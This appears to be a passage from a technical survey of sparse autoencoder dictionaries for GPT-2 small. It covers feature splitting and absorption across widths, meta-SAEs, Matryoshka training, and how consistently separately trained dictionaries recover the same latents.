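A dashboard describes one latent in one dictionary, and a dictionary of a different width may divide the same text differently. The narrowest dictionary Bloom trained for layer 8 has a single latent for the days of the week. A dictionary with 64 times as many latents has separate latents for Monday, Tuesday and so on. An inventory of GPT-2's features could list "day of the week" or the seven days, and the training loss gives no direct evidence about which the model uses.

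### Eight dictionaries for one layer

To study the effect of width, Bloom trained eight ReLU dictionaries on the residual stream before block 8, doubling the width each time from 768 to 98,304 latents. In Bloom's training log, under the username jbloom, all eight have the same random seed, and their L1 coefficient and number of training tokens match those of the main suite. The series is called *Feature Splitting for GPT2-Small* on Neuronpedia.

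The L0 and error figures below come from Leask and colleagues. The last column shows approximate loss increases, calculated from their loss-recovered scores using GPT-2's normal loss (3.3) and its loss when zeros replace the activations (11.28, from the log).

| Latents | L0 | Squared error | Loss recovered | Loss increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 91.5% | 0.68 |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 | 94.2% | 0.46 |
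| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 95.5% | 0.36 |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 | 96.5% | 0.28 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 97.1% | 0.23 |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 | 97.5% | 0.20 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 97.8% | 0.18 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 98.0% | 0.16 |

The first doubling lowers the loss increase by about 0.22 and the last by about 0.02. L0 levels off at around 43, so the wider dictionaries contain many more latents, but about the same number are active on each token.

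The 24,576-latent dictionary is not interchangeable with the layer 8 dictionary in Bloom's main suite. Its L0 is 42.9, compared with 65.5 for the layer 8 dictionary, even though the model card, *Feature Splitting SAEs*, describes the method as identical. The reason for the difference is unclear.

### Splitting, absorption and composition

A wider dictionary can differ from a narrower one in at least three ways that are easy to confuse.

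| | How the concepts are related | Latents in the wider dictionary | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Splitting | special cases of one concept | "Monday", "Tuesday" and so on | one entry for "day of the week" |
| Absorption | one concept implies the other | "India" and "Asia, except India" | a reliable latent for "Asia" |
| Composition | independent of each other | "blue square", "blue circle" and so on | separate entries for "blue" and "square" |

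Splitting does the least harm to an inventory because one can regroup the split latents. In the weekday example, Bussmann and Leask found that the narrow dictionary's latent points roughly in the average direction of the wide dictionary's latents for individual days. The wide dictionary also has latents that respond to several days.

A commenter on their post asked whether split latents are separate variations on a concept or parts of a mixture. Separate variations would rarely occur together, while parts of a mixture would usually occur together in varying proportions, like the red, green and blue that make up a colour. In GPT-2 small, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom found both independent latents and clusters of latents that occur together. The clusters were smaller and less common in wider dictionaries, so mixtures seem to be more of a problem in narrow ones.

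Absorption leaves gaps that are hard to notice. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) gives the example of a latent that seems to detect words starting with S but fails on some of them because other latents cover those cases instead. The latent's dashboard would show only words that start with S, so it would not reveal the exceptions.

Researchers usually measure absorption with first letters, since a computer can easily check the answers. They train a linear probe to detect the letter from the model's activations, pick out the latents that detect it best, and look for words that the probe gets right and the latents miss. According to *Tree SAE* (2026), the same task also measures splitting, which counts as present if adding another latent raises the F1 score, a combination of precision and recall, by more than 0.03. Researchers usually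 measure composition less directly, by the average cosine similarity between each latent and its nearest neighbour in the same dictionary. Splitting can raise this average too.

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* describes another pattern, called sharding, in which several latents write nearly the same direction but respond to different contexts. In a top-k SAE for Pythia-160M, one latent is active on "the" and another mainly on "whose" and the possessive "'s". Their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74, but their encoder directions only 0.21. The first was active 316 times and the second 57 times, but they were active together only 7 times. Adding either decoder direction to the stream raised the score of the same next token, "aim", by about 0.6. The two latents would be separate entries in an inventory based on when latents are active, but a single entry in an inventory based on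 what they write.

### Why sparsity rewards composites

Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes, each with its own direction, and every token describes one coloured shape. Leask and colleagues compare two dictionaries for this model:

| | Six latents | Nine latents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entries | red, green, blue, circle, square, triangle | red circle, red square and the other seven combinations |
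| Active on a blue square | 2 | 1 |
| Total activation on a blue square | 2 | 1.41 |
| Reconstruction | exact | exact |

The last two rows assume that blue and square are at right angles and each have strength 1. Their sum has length √2, so a single latent of length 1 in that direction needs an activation of about 1.41, compared with a total of 2 for separate latents. This lowers the L1 penalty by 29% with no loss of accuracy, but the nine entries don't show that the model uses only six directions. A top-k SAE has no L1 penalty, but its training also favors composite latents, because each takes up one of the k places instead of two.

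Representing ten colours and ten shapes takes 20 latents if each colour and shape has its own, but 100 if each combination does. A narrow dictionary has too few latents for this, so composites should become more common as the width grows. In the training log, the average total activation per token fell from 170 to 143 between widths of 1,536 and 24,576 latents, even though L0 rose slightly. This is consistent with more composites, but latents that fit the model's directions better could also have caused the fall.

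The same arithmetic explains absorption. Let p be the direction for "starts with S" and c, at right angles to it, the direction for the word "short". The stream is p on most S-words and p + c on "short". One solution has a latent for each direction, and both are active on "short", for a total activation of 2. In the other, the "short" latent writes p + c alone, with an activation of 1.41. The "starts with S" latent has the encoder p − c, so its activation is 1 on other S-words and 0 on "short". Both solutions reconstruct every word exactly, but the second is sparser. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves more generally that the sparsity loss falls as absorption increases from none (δ = 0) to full (δ = 1), provided that the more specific feature ever occurs.

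### Stitching two dictionaries together

Reconstruction improves with width, but this could be because wider dictionaries contain new information or because they describe the same information in finer detail. Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, separated these effects by moving latents from a wide dictionary into a narrow one. If A is the set of latents from the narrow dictionary and B the set from the wide one, the stitched reconstruction is

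x̂ = αb_A + (1 − α)b_B + Σ_A zᵢdᵢ + Σ_B zⱼdⱼ

Each latent keeps its own activation z and decoder direction d. The two decoder biases, b_A and b_B, are almost identical, and α is the share of the latents that come from the narrow dictionary. The procedure is:

1. Take a latent from the wide dictionary and find its highest cosine similarity to any decoder direction in the narrow one.
2. Call the latent novel if this is 0.7 or less, and a reconstruction latent if it is higher.
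3. Add the novel latents to the narrow dictionary one by one.
4. Link every narrow latent to every wide latent with a similarity above 0.7, which produces groups such as one parent with two children.
5. In each group, replace the narrow latents with the wide ones.

Reconstruction latents have to replace similar latents in the smaller dictionary because adding them would count the same information twice. For example, the dictionaries with 768 and 1,536 latents each have a latent for the word "with", and the directions of these two latents have a cosine similarity of 0.99. If each latent writes its direction at strength 2, a stitched dictionary containing both writes nearly the same direction at a strength of about 4.

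A latent for "make sure" in the 1,536-latent dictionary has no such counterpart. Its closest match in the narrower dictionary, for words like "suggest" and "note", has a similarity of only 0.35. The narrower dictionary seems to be missing something, since its squared error rises by 0.59 when the "make sure" latent is active, compared with 0.29 for the wider one.

### How well the threshold works

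Bussmann and Leask tested the threshold by adding each of the 1,536 latents to the 768-latent dictionary separately:

| Effect of adding the latent | Novel | Reconstruction | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Error falls | 628 | 281 | 909 |
| Error rises | 29 | 598 | 627 |
| Total | 657 | 879 | 1,536 |

The threshold correctly predicts whether the error rises or falls for 80% of latents, compared with 59% for always guessing that it falls. Of the latents it classifies as novel, 96% lower the error, but so do 32% of those it classifies as reconstruction latents. Most of its mistakes are in the second group, so it probably undercounts the latents that add information.

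The 0.7 threshold is partly a judgement call. It is close to 1/√2, the cosine of 45 degrees, and is roughly where the average effect changes sign. Leask and colleagues used 0.4 for two SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, so shares of novel latents are not comparable between models. The measure also ignores the encoders, but for pairs of latents with a similarity above 0.5, decoder similarity agrees well with how similarly the latents activate (R² = 0.87).

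### Do the novel latents run out?

The 657 novel latents are 43% of the 1,536-latent dictionary. Across the series, Bussmann and Leask put the share at about 35%. Random variation between runs probably explains little of this, because two dictionaries of equal width share 94% of their latents by the same threshold.

We can estimate how the share changes from what they call Frankenstein SAEs. These start with the 768-latent dictionary and go through the wider ones in order, adding every latent with a similarity below 0.7 to all those collected so far. The post gives sizes of 1,425, 10,485 and about 40,200 latents at different stages. If the second stage includes everything up to the 12,288-latent dictionary, the shares are:

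| Dictionaries added | Latents in them | Latents kept | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,536 | 1,536 | 657 | 43% |
| 3,072 to 12,288 | 21,504 | 9,060 | 42% |
| 24,576 and 49,152 | 73,728 | about 29,700 | 40% |

The share barely falls, so there is no sign that the list is nearly complete at 49,152 latents. But latents in wider dictionaries activate less often and so have fewer training examples, which means more of them could be noise. The 94% figure does not rule this out, since it comes from dictionaries with 3,072 latents.

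After its decoder is retrained, the largest Frankenstein SAE reconstructs better than the ordinary SAE with 98,304 latents, but it uses far more latents per token. Even the 10,485-latent version has an L0 of 110, compared with 44 for the ordinary SAE with 12,288 latents. A commenter pointed out that reconstruction error and L0 are only meaningful together, and Bussmann and Leask agreed that they had not shown a better trade-off between the two.

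Stitching can also turn one dictionary gradually into another. Leask and colleagues went from 768 latents to 12,288 in four steps. In each step, adding the novel latents lowered the error and raised L0, and swapping the groups then brought L0 down again. Most swaps raise the error when made alone, as Bussmann and Leask report, but over a whole step the swaps lowered it on average. After all the swaps, the stitched dictionary is nearly identical to the wider one, so the end point is unsurprising. But the intermediate steps show that a wider dictionary both captures new information and describes old information more sparsely.

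In some groups, a single wide latent could have a similarity above 0.7 to several narrow ones, which looked more like combining than splitting.

### An SAE for the latents themselves

To look for combinations directly, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE on the 49,152-latent dictionary. Its training examples are that dictionary's decoder directions, with no text or activations. It has 2,304 meta-latents, uses the BatchTopK rule, and approximates each decoder direction d as

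d ≈ b + m₁u₁ + m₂u₂ + …

where each u is the direction of a meta-latent, each m is its activation, and about four are active on average. These approximations explain 55% of the variance in the decoder directions.

*Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs* (Bussmann, Pearce and Leask, 2024) lists the parts of a latent for Albert Einstein. The table's right-hand column gives the six latents in the 3,072-latent dictionary most similar to the Einstein latent, matched by topic where possible.

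| Meta-latent | Activation | Latent in the 3,072-latent dictionary | Cosine similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| science and scientists | 0.31 | science and scientists | 0.39 |
| prominent figures | 0.30 | prominent figures | 0.37 |
| astronomical terms | 0.25 | the Moon, asteroids, spacecraft | 0.30 |
| German names, places and words | 0.21 | Germany or Germans | 0.31 |
| electricity and energy | 0.20 | economics, maths or physics | 0.39 |
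| words starting with a capital E | 0.19 | WikiLeaks, Airbnb and other organisations | 0.29 |

The parts are plausible but incomplete. Einstein worked on relativity, not electricity, and relativity is probably too rare a topic to get its own meta-latent. If the six directions were at right angles, they would account for only 37% (the sum of their squared activations) of the Einstein direction's squared length. The rest could be specific to Einstein or consist of parts the meta-SAE missed.

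Other decompositions vary in quality. A rugby latent has parts for sports, sports leagues, Ireland and words starting with R. A latent for the Android operating system has parts for mobile phones and operating systems, but also one for cities in California. The most common meta-latent is active on 2% of the dictionary and has no clear meaning. In a larger test, GPT-4o-mini used explanations of a latent's parts to pick the right latent out of five in 73% of 1,000 cases, where guessing would give 20%. The other four options were random latents, so getting the general topic right was often enough to pick correctly.

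The meta-latents resemble the latents of narrower dictionaries. Many closely match a latent in the 3,072-latent dictionary but none in the 49,152-latent one. When Bussmann, Pearce and Leask replaced the meta-SAE's directions with their closest matches from dictionaries of 768 to 6,144 latents and retrained its encoder, its approximations became only slightly worse. This suggests that many latents in the wide dictionary are combinations of those in a narrow one.

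The two methods still group latents differently. When Bussmann, Pearce and Leask linked latents that share a meta-latent, and separately linked those close to the same narrow latent, only 29% of the links agreed. A commenter suggested that this may be because a meta-SAE weights every latent equally, however rarely it is active, whereas an ordinary SAE gives more weight to common ones.

They also trained one meta-SAE on all eight dictionaries to see what happens when a latent splits. The 24,576-latent dictionary has a latent for "talk" with a single meta-latent, for talking and speaking. In the next dictionary, most of the more specific latents keep that meta-latent and add others. The latent for "talk" as a noun adds one for verbs used as nouns, and the latent for "talk" at the start of a sentence adds one for commands. This may be partly an artefact, because latents that recur at several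 widths appear several times in the training data, which makes them more likely to get a meta-latent of their own.

### Changing Tokyo's language

If GPT-2 uses these parts, changing one should change the model's behaviour in a specific way. Bussmann, Pearce and Leask tested this with the latents for Tokyo and Paris. Replacing the whole Tokyo latent with the Paris one made GPT-2 predict France, French, Europe and the euro in sentences about Tokyo. They then rebuilt the Tokyo latent without its parts for cities, Japan and names starting with T, and added Paris's part for Romance languages. GPT-2 now predicted French and the euro, but still predicted Japan as the country and Asia as the continent.

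The edit is weak evidence that the meta-latents are real units of the model. "Japan" was about 325 times as likely as "France" before the edit and still 2.7 times as likely after it. The edit was found by trying every combination of parts, and this search succeeded for only four of the fifteen possible combinations of changed attributes. One of the successful edits changed Tokyo's country to France by adding a part for words ending in "-us", which has no obvious connection to France.

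### From these results to "not canonical"

Leask and colleagues conclude that SAEs are unlikely to produce a canonical dictionary. Their argument has four steps:

1. A canonical dictionary would be complete, unique and indivisible.
2. Narrow dictionaries are incomplete, because novel latents from wider ones improve their reconstructions.
3. Wide dictionaries are divisible, because a meta-SAE can break their latents into meaningful parts.
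4. So no single width gives a complete list of indivisible features.

The second step has the most direct support, but the evidence shows only that the narrow dictionaries miss information about the activations, which GPT-2 might not use. The fourth step goes beyond the experiments, since the meta-SAE results come mostly from one dictionary at one layer and nobody has tested every width. It is still a reasonable extrapolation, because narrow dictionaries have too few latents for all the features and wider ones have more latents available for composites.

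Most of the disagreement is about the third step. A commenter on the meta-SAE post doubted that compressing a dictionary shows that its entries are composites, because even an ideal dictionary might allow a smaller, slightly inaccurate meta-SAE that drops rare properties. A project member replied that an ideal dictionary would have no structure relating its features, so a meta-SAE would have nothing to find, but was unsure whether such a dictionary is possible or desirable.

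The decoder directions must share a lot of geometric structure, because chance alone cannot explain the 55%. By a rough calculation, the best four of 2,304 random directions would capture about 5% of a random 768-dimensional vector. Training would raise that somewhat, but 55% is far higher.

However, latents can share geometry without being composed of shared parts. GPT-2 could represent Einstein with a single direction and place it near those for other scientists because similar directions are useful for similar predictions. A meta-SAE would then find a "scientist" part even if the model never handles that part separately, and an accurate dictionary of the model would fail the test for indivisibility. Telling the two cases apart would require testing whether later layers respond to the "scientist" part of the Einstein latent as they do for other scientists. The Tokyo edits are a first attempt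 at such a test.

Bussmann, Pearce and Leask accept much of this. They do not claim to have found the true units, and they note that a meta-SAE as wide as the original dictionary would learn the same latents. They add that the Einstein latent may be the better unit for some purposes.

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, from October 2026, calls a unit atomic if an explanation assigns responsibility to it directly without breaking it down further, so what counts as atomic depends on the chosen level of detail. "Einstein" could be atomic in an explanation of how GPT-2 recalls facts about physicists, but composite in an explanation of how it represents nationality. This fits the advice from Leask and colleagues to try several dictionary widths for each task. When they used single latents to classify text in eight datasets, no width was best on all of them. On a test of removing one concept without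 affecting others, wider dictionaries tended to do worse, though not with every increase in width.

### Matryoshka SAEs and other remedies

Another response is to change the training so that composites no longer pay. Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, put the latents in order and require the first few to reconstruct the activation by themselves. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) gives the reconstruction from the first m latents as

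x̂⁽ᵐ⁾ = b_dec + z₁d₁ + … + z_m d_m

Training adds up the errors from reconstructing with only the first m latents, for several values of m from small to the full width. Suppose "starts with S" is among the first 500 latents and "short" is number 5,000. If the "starts with S" latent switched off on "short", the reconstruction from the first 500 latents would miss the initial S and the loss would rise, so training tends to keep the broad latent active.

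In tests on Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka SAEs had much less absorption, splitting and composition than other designs, with competitive reconstruction, according to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). The extra reconstructions increase the compute needed for training. Ordering the latents does not guarantee that another training run would find the same broad ones.

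*Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (2026) goes too far in describing the nested design as preventing absorption. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) distinguishes hard absorption, where the broad latent switches off, from soft absorption, where it stays on but weakens as the specific latent gets stronger. Matryoshka SAEs reduce the hard form but remain prone to the soft one. For example, a latent for "Asia" might activate on "India", but much more weakly than on other Asian countries.

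The theory also has a gap. *HiPACE* (2026) considers a toy model with one broad feature and many specific ones, and a Matryoshka SAE whose smallest level has a single latent. The argument that this latent will learn the broad feature needs a further assumption, for example about how researchers centre the data, because the average activation also contains a little of every specific feature.

Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, turned the meta-SAE from a test into part of the training. While the main SAE trains, a small meta-SAE keeps trying to rebuild its decoder directions, and the main SAE pays a penalty for each direction d that is easy to rebuild:

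penalty = exp(−‖d − d̂‖² / σ²)

Here d̂ is the meta-SAE's approximation of a direction, and σ² sets how close the two must be for a large penalty. The penalty is near 1 when the approximation is close and near 0 when it is poor.

Levinson tested this at layer 20 of GPT-2 large with 20,480 latents. The best settings produced small gains. The average correlation between when two latents are active fell by 7.5%, and fuzzing scores rose from 0.230 to 0.248 on a scale where 0 is chance, though only 51.6% of matched latents scored higher than before. Error and loss rose modestly, with squared error up 9.3% and the loss increase going from 2.5% to 3.1% of the model's normal loss.

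In one example, an ordinary SAE had a single latent for "too", while the new one had separate latents for "too hot" and "me too". Their fuzzing scores were 0.68 and 0.17, compared with 0.73 for the original, so the split did not make them easier to explain. It is also unclear whether the method would help with a latent like Einstein, and Levinson suggests that keeping such a latent may be a good use of the dictionary. With a penalty about three times as strong, latents were active together more often than in the ordinary SAE. Levinson attributes this to the penalty forcing directions apart even where their overlap reflected real structure in the data.

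## Whether separately trained dictionaries agree

In a comment on *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, Bloom suggested training many SAEs on one model to see whether they give very similar results, much as biologists sequence the same DNA many times before trusting the result. Agreement would be a reason to think the SAEs had found the model's own features. Neither Bloom's suite nor OpenAI's includes a second run of any dictionary, but other researchers have since made the comparison, several of them on GPT-2 small.

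### Matching the latents of two dictionaries

Latent 100 in one dictionary has no reason to correspond to latent 100 in another, because shuffling an SAE's latents doesn't change what it does. So the first step is to find each latent's counterpart, and there are three common ways to do it:

- **Nearest neighbour.** For each latent in the first dictionary, take the latent in the second with the most similar decoder direction. Several latents can end up with the same counterpart.
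- **One-to-one assignment.** The Hungarian algorithm gives every latent a different partner and makes the total similarity as high as possible.
- **Correlation of activations.** Run both SAEs on the same text and pair latents that activate on the same tokens. This also works for SAEs from two different models, whose directions are not comparable, and *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) uses it for that purpose.

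Suppose latent a₁ has cosine similarities of 0.9 to b₁ and 0.3 to b₂, while a₂ has similarities of 0.8 to b₁ and 0.4 to b₂. Nearest-neighbour matching pairs both a₁ and a₂ with b₁, so both count as matched at a threshold of 0.7. One-to-one assignment pairs a₁ with b₁ and a₂ with b₂, and only the first pair passes. In practice, the two methods rarely disagree this much. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that both methods gave nearly identical sets of matched latents.

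The threshold matters more. Most studies follow Leask and colleagues in using a cosine similarity of 0.7. A match this close can't arise by chance, since a random direction's best match among 16,384 others would have a similarity of only about 0.14. But when a latent barely passes, only about half of its squared length lies along its counterpart. Gerasimov and colleagues found that a stricter threshold lowers agreement for every kind of SAE but leaves their ranking unchanged. The definition of a match matters too. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the average best similarity, the share of latents above 0.7, and the share that meets a stricter test in which the encoder directions must also match.

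### Different random seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2026; preprint January 2025) used the strict definition in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained top-k SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of an MLP in Pythia 160M. Every run used the same text in the same order, so only the random starting weights differed. Two runs shared 42% of their latents. Two SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Even with nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a run's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

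Their models also included GPT-2 (presumably the small version), on which ReLU and Gated SAEs trained with an L1 penalty agreed more than top-k SAEs did. Earlier studies of GPT-2 small had found more than 90% agreement, but with narrower ReLU dictionaries. Braun and colleagues had also found that the training goal matters. Their ordinary SAEs and those trained with downstream reconstruction learned similar latents from different seeds, but the SAEs trained only to preserve the model's output did not. Many sets of directions seem to preserve GPT-2's output about equally well.

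Many of the unshared latents are interpretable. Paulo and Belrose had a language model explain the Pythia latents and score the explanations. Latents found in more runs scored higher on average, but a significant fraction of those found in only one run also scored well. One of these responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and had a detection score of 0.865. Its assigned match in the other run had a similarity of 0.10 and responded to something unrelated.

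Gerasimov and colleagues provide the best evidence for GPT-2 small. They trained 96 top-k SAEs on the stream after block 7, which is Bloom's layer 8, and counted how often each latent of one run reappeared in the others. The average was about 75%. They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. Here are some of their results, all for 16,384 latents:

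| Kind of SAE | L0 | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Top-k | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| Top-k | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The ReLU SAEs are by far the most repeatable, so Bloom's dictionaries are probably more repeatable than OpenAI's, though both suites are wider than the SAEs in this test. However, the ReLU SAEs explain less variance with 62 active latents than a top-k SAE does with 32. As training increased from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents in the top-k SAEs fell and then levelled off at about 8%.

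The unstable latents matter less to the model. They are active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues compensated by switching off four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, but this still degraded the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than switching off the stable ones. The word "substring" appears in 39% of the explanations for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appears in 4% and 32%. A typical unstable latent responds to words that begin with "Tro", and a typical stable one to "no longer" and similar phrases.

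They also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Nearly all the stability disappeared, but the latents could still get high explanation scores, as Heap and colleagues had found with random Pythia models. Repeating the training therefore reveals a problem that explanation scores miss.

### Different training text

*SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* (February 2025) varied the training text as well as the seed. Its author trained 73 SAEs on GPT-2 small, most of them top-k and at layer 8, and matched latents by nearest neighbour. The training texts included TinyStories, a collection of synthetic children's stories, and the Pile and RedPajama, which are broad mixtures of text.

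| What differs between the two SAEs | Latents matched |
| --- | --- |
| Text: TinyStories or RedPajama | 6% |
| Text: OpenWebText or TinyStories | 15% |
| Text: OpenWebText or RedPajama | 24% |
| Text: the Pile or RedPajama | 29% |
| Sparsity: k of 16, 32 or 64 | 43–56% |
| Design: top-k, BatchTopK or JumpReLU | 54–60% |
| Seed, with 12,288 latents | 55% |
| Seed, with 3,072 latents | 83% |

(The last four rows are for SAEs trained on OpenWebText.)

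Some of the training text's effect is harmless. Children's stories contain no Supreme Court citations, so an SAE trained on them can't learn a latent for those citations, whether or not GPT-2 has such a feature. This explains the differences between SAEs trained on the Pile and RedPajama less well, because the two datasets contain much of the same kind of text. The more worrying possibility is that an SAE gives a concept its own latent because the concept is common in the training text, not because GPT-2 uses it. The matching percentages don't distinguish between these two causes.

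The study also found that the average latent activation in GPT-2 small rises and falls about twice over 1,024 tokens, as expected from a projection of the helix that the position embeddings form. At layers 1 to 3 it rises and falls four times. Shuffling the position embeddings or setting them to zero removes the pattern. In a ReLU SAE, the latents of the first few layers also split into a strongly active group and a weakly active one. The author suggests that a separate set of position latents exists only in early layers and causes both effects, but calls the idea speculative and notes that single-token latents could explain the split instead.

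If position latents are common in early layers, the length of the training passages should affect how well dictionaries agree in those layers. *Understanding positional features in layer 0 SAEs* reports that these latents overfit to short passages, and that at later positions the SAE behaves as if the token were much nearer the start.

### Bloom's dictionaries against OpenAI's

There appears to be no published match between the latents of the two suites. The February 2025 study plots activations from one of Bloom's SAEs alongside those from a top-k SAE, but it does not match their latents. These are the main differences a comparison would have to deal with:

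| | Bloom | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reads the stream | before each block | after each block (and after attention) |
| Latents | 24,576 | 32,768 or 131,072 |
| Sparsity | L1 penalty, L0 of 12 to 71 | top-k, with k apparently 32 |
| Input | original length | centred and rescaled to length 1 |
| Training passages | 128 tokens | 64 tokens |

The first row is easy to handle because Bloom's layer 8 and OpenAI's layer 7 read the same vector. Normalisation isn't a serious obstacle either, since rescaling a vector doesn't change its direction and the centring that Gao and colleagues used removes only one of the 768 dimensions. Width is harder to handle because, even if each of Bloom's latents had its own counterpart in OpenAI's wider dictionary, 81% of OpenAI's latents would have none. A fair comparison would therefore report the match in both directions.

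The closest thing to a comparison is that the same dense latents recur across layer 8 dictionaries. But those dictionaries all came from OpenAI, and dense latents are a tiny part of any dictionary.

### ICA Lens: a different method

Two SAEs might agree only because they have the same kind of training objective. A stronger test is whether a different method finds the same directions. Neuronpedia's *GPT2-Small* page has listed one since November 2026, ICA Lens, which uses independent component analysis. Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, fitted it to a million activations from each layer as follows:

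1. Rescale every activation vector to length 1 and subtract the mean.
2. Whiten the data, so that it varies equally in all directions.
3. Rotate the axes until the values along each one are as far from a bell curve as possible.

The third step works because a mixture of many independent quantities tends towards a bell curve, whereas a direction that isolates one sparse feature gives values near zero on most tokens and very large values on a few. The procedure doesn't require the reconstruction to be sparse. It finds at most 768 components, one for each dimension of the stream, and fewer in layers where the fitting doesn't converge. Each component can take positive or negative values, so its two ends may need different labels.

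Liu and Han could label most of what they found. Of 50 random components from GPT-2 small, 44 received a label in which the annotator had high confidence. They then looked for the most similar decoder direction in a public SAE, apparently OpenAI's 32,768-latent dictionary (one match is latent 29,658, a number too high for Bloom's). Most similarities were moderate. Three examples show the range:

| Component | Best similarity | SAE latent on the component's top example |
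| --- | --- | --- |
| "conditional repetition", layer 10 | 0.75 | active, ranked 14th |
| "after", layer 0 | 0.44 | active, ranked 1st |
| "water, removed", layer 0 | 0.10 | inactive |

A threshold can miss a plausible match. In the middle row, the "after" component has no counterpart at 0.7, even though its nearest latent is the most active one on the word "after". The two methods also differ in how activations spread across words. In a sentence about a bank, SAE latents mostly peaked on single words, while some ICA components stayed active across "bank", "deposit", "check" and "cash".

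GPT-2's activations along SAE decoder directions are distributed much less like a bell curve than its activations along random directions, although SAE training doesn't optimize for this. So the two methods find some of the same structure in the activations, but rarely the same set of directions.

### More repeatable dictionaries

*Position* (2025) argues that the field should prioritize agreement between runs, and proposes a standard score for it. Several groups have since tried to increase agreement. *Aligned Training* (2026) requires the dot product of each latent's encoder and decoder directions to equal 1, which reduces the number of solutions training can reach. This improved agreement for both ReLU and top-k SAEs. Archetypal SAEs, an earlier remedy, tie directions to examples in the training data, but *Aligned Training* attributes their apparent stability to starting the runs from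 the same weights.

*Beyond SAEs* attributes disagreement between separately trained dictionaries to the encoder. A single encoder pass only approximates which latents should be active and how strongly, and the decoder learns from these errors. The paper's method, ConSDL, drops the encoder and searches for the best activations separately for each token, which makes training slower. Across four models, including GPT-2 small at layer 9, the average similarity between matched directions was 0.84. That is 17.6% higher than the average of six SAE designs, but only 1.9% higher than the best of them. The correlation between the activations of matched latents improved by 13.3% over the best design.

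Gerasimov and colleagues kept the training method but pooled the latents of several top-k SAEs. They removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 latents that reappeared most often across runs, and trained the combined SAE briefly on 2 million tokens. It explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE. Its latents had slightly better explanation scores (0.850 against 0.818), but it did slightly worse on two tests of editing the model.

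### A larger set of features, or an arbitrary choice?

Runs may disagree because GPT-2 has more features than a dictionary can hold, and each run learns a different selection. The interpretable latents that appear in only one run fit this explanation well. If it were the full explanation, wider dictionaries should agree more, because each would hold more of the full set. In the February 2025 study, agreement between seeds instead fell from 83% to 55% as the width grew, contrary to its author's expectation. The explanation could still hold if wider dictionaries also describe features in finer detail, because the set they select from would grow too. Gerasimov and colleagues got mixed results. As the width grew from 16,384 to 65,536 latents, the unstable share fell from 22% to 9% at layer 4 but rose slightly at layer 10.

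The other reading is that part of the decomposition is arbitrary. Gerasimov and colleagues use artificial data in 32 dimensions to show how this could happen. Eighty features had their own directions, and another 20 all lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 in nearly every run. They also found the plane but divided it up differently each time, so latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The unstable latents of GPT-2 behave somewhat like this, since they span closely similar spaces from one run to another. But that space is much larger than a plane, effectively using about 450 to 500 of the stream's 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for stable latents. Arbitrary choice within a shared space is therefore a plausible cause of the instability, but Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that it explains every unstable latent.

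Disagreement doesn't prove that there is no true list of directions, either. *Beyond SAEs* includes artificial data built from a known list, with about 60 directions active at once. When the list had 3,072 directions, top-k SAEs recovered it almost perfectly, with an average similarity of 0.98. When it had 12,288, training failed to find it, and the similarity was 0.18, not far above chance.

Agreement between separately trained dictionaries does not prove that a latent is a real unit of the model. The L1 penalty favours composites such as "blue square" in every run, so two runs can easily learn the same ones. This may be one reason ReLU dictionaries are so repeatable.

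For GPT-2 small at this layer, the evidence suggests that half to four fifths of the latents form a stable core, which accounts for most of the reconstruction, while the rest depend partly on the training run. A latent's dashboard doesn't show which group it belongs to. Training a second copy of one of Bloom's dictionaries would help to determine this, and would take about three hours and cost less than $2 at the prices Bloom paid.

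## How latents change from early to late layers

The usual account is that early latents respond to single words, middle ones respond to contexts and topics, and late ones promote particular next tokens. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) traces part of this account to Yun and colleagues, who reported in 2021 that shallow layers capture low-level features and deep layers capture high-level patterns. The dictionaries for GPT-2 small broadly fit this account, but latents that respond to only a few words are still common at layer 8, and many latents hardly change from one layer to the next. A difference between the dictionaries for two layers may not come from GPT-2, since two dictionaries trained on the same layer often disagree.

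### From words to contexts to predictions

Here is one latent from each part of the model:

| Where | Latent | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bloom's layer 2 | 24349 | responds to "evidence" in court cases, economics and science |
| Bloom's layer 7 | 5871 | responds to "Special" in the titles of law-enforcement officials |
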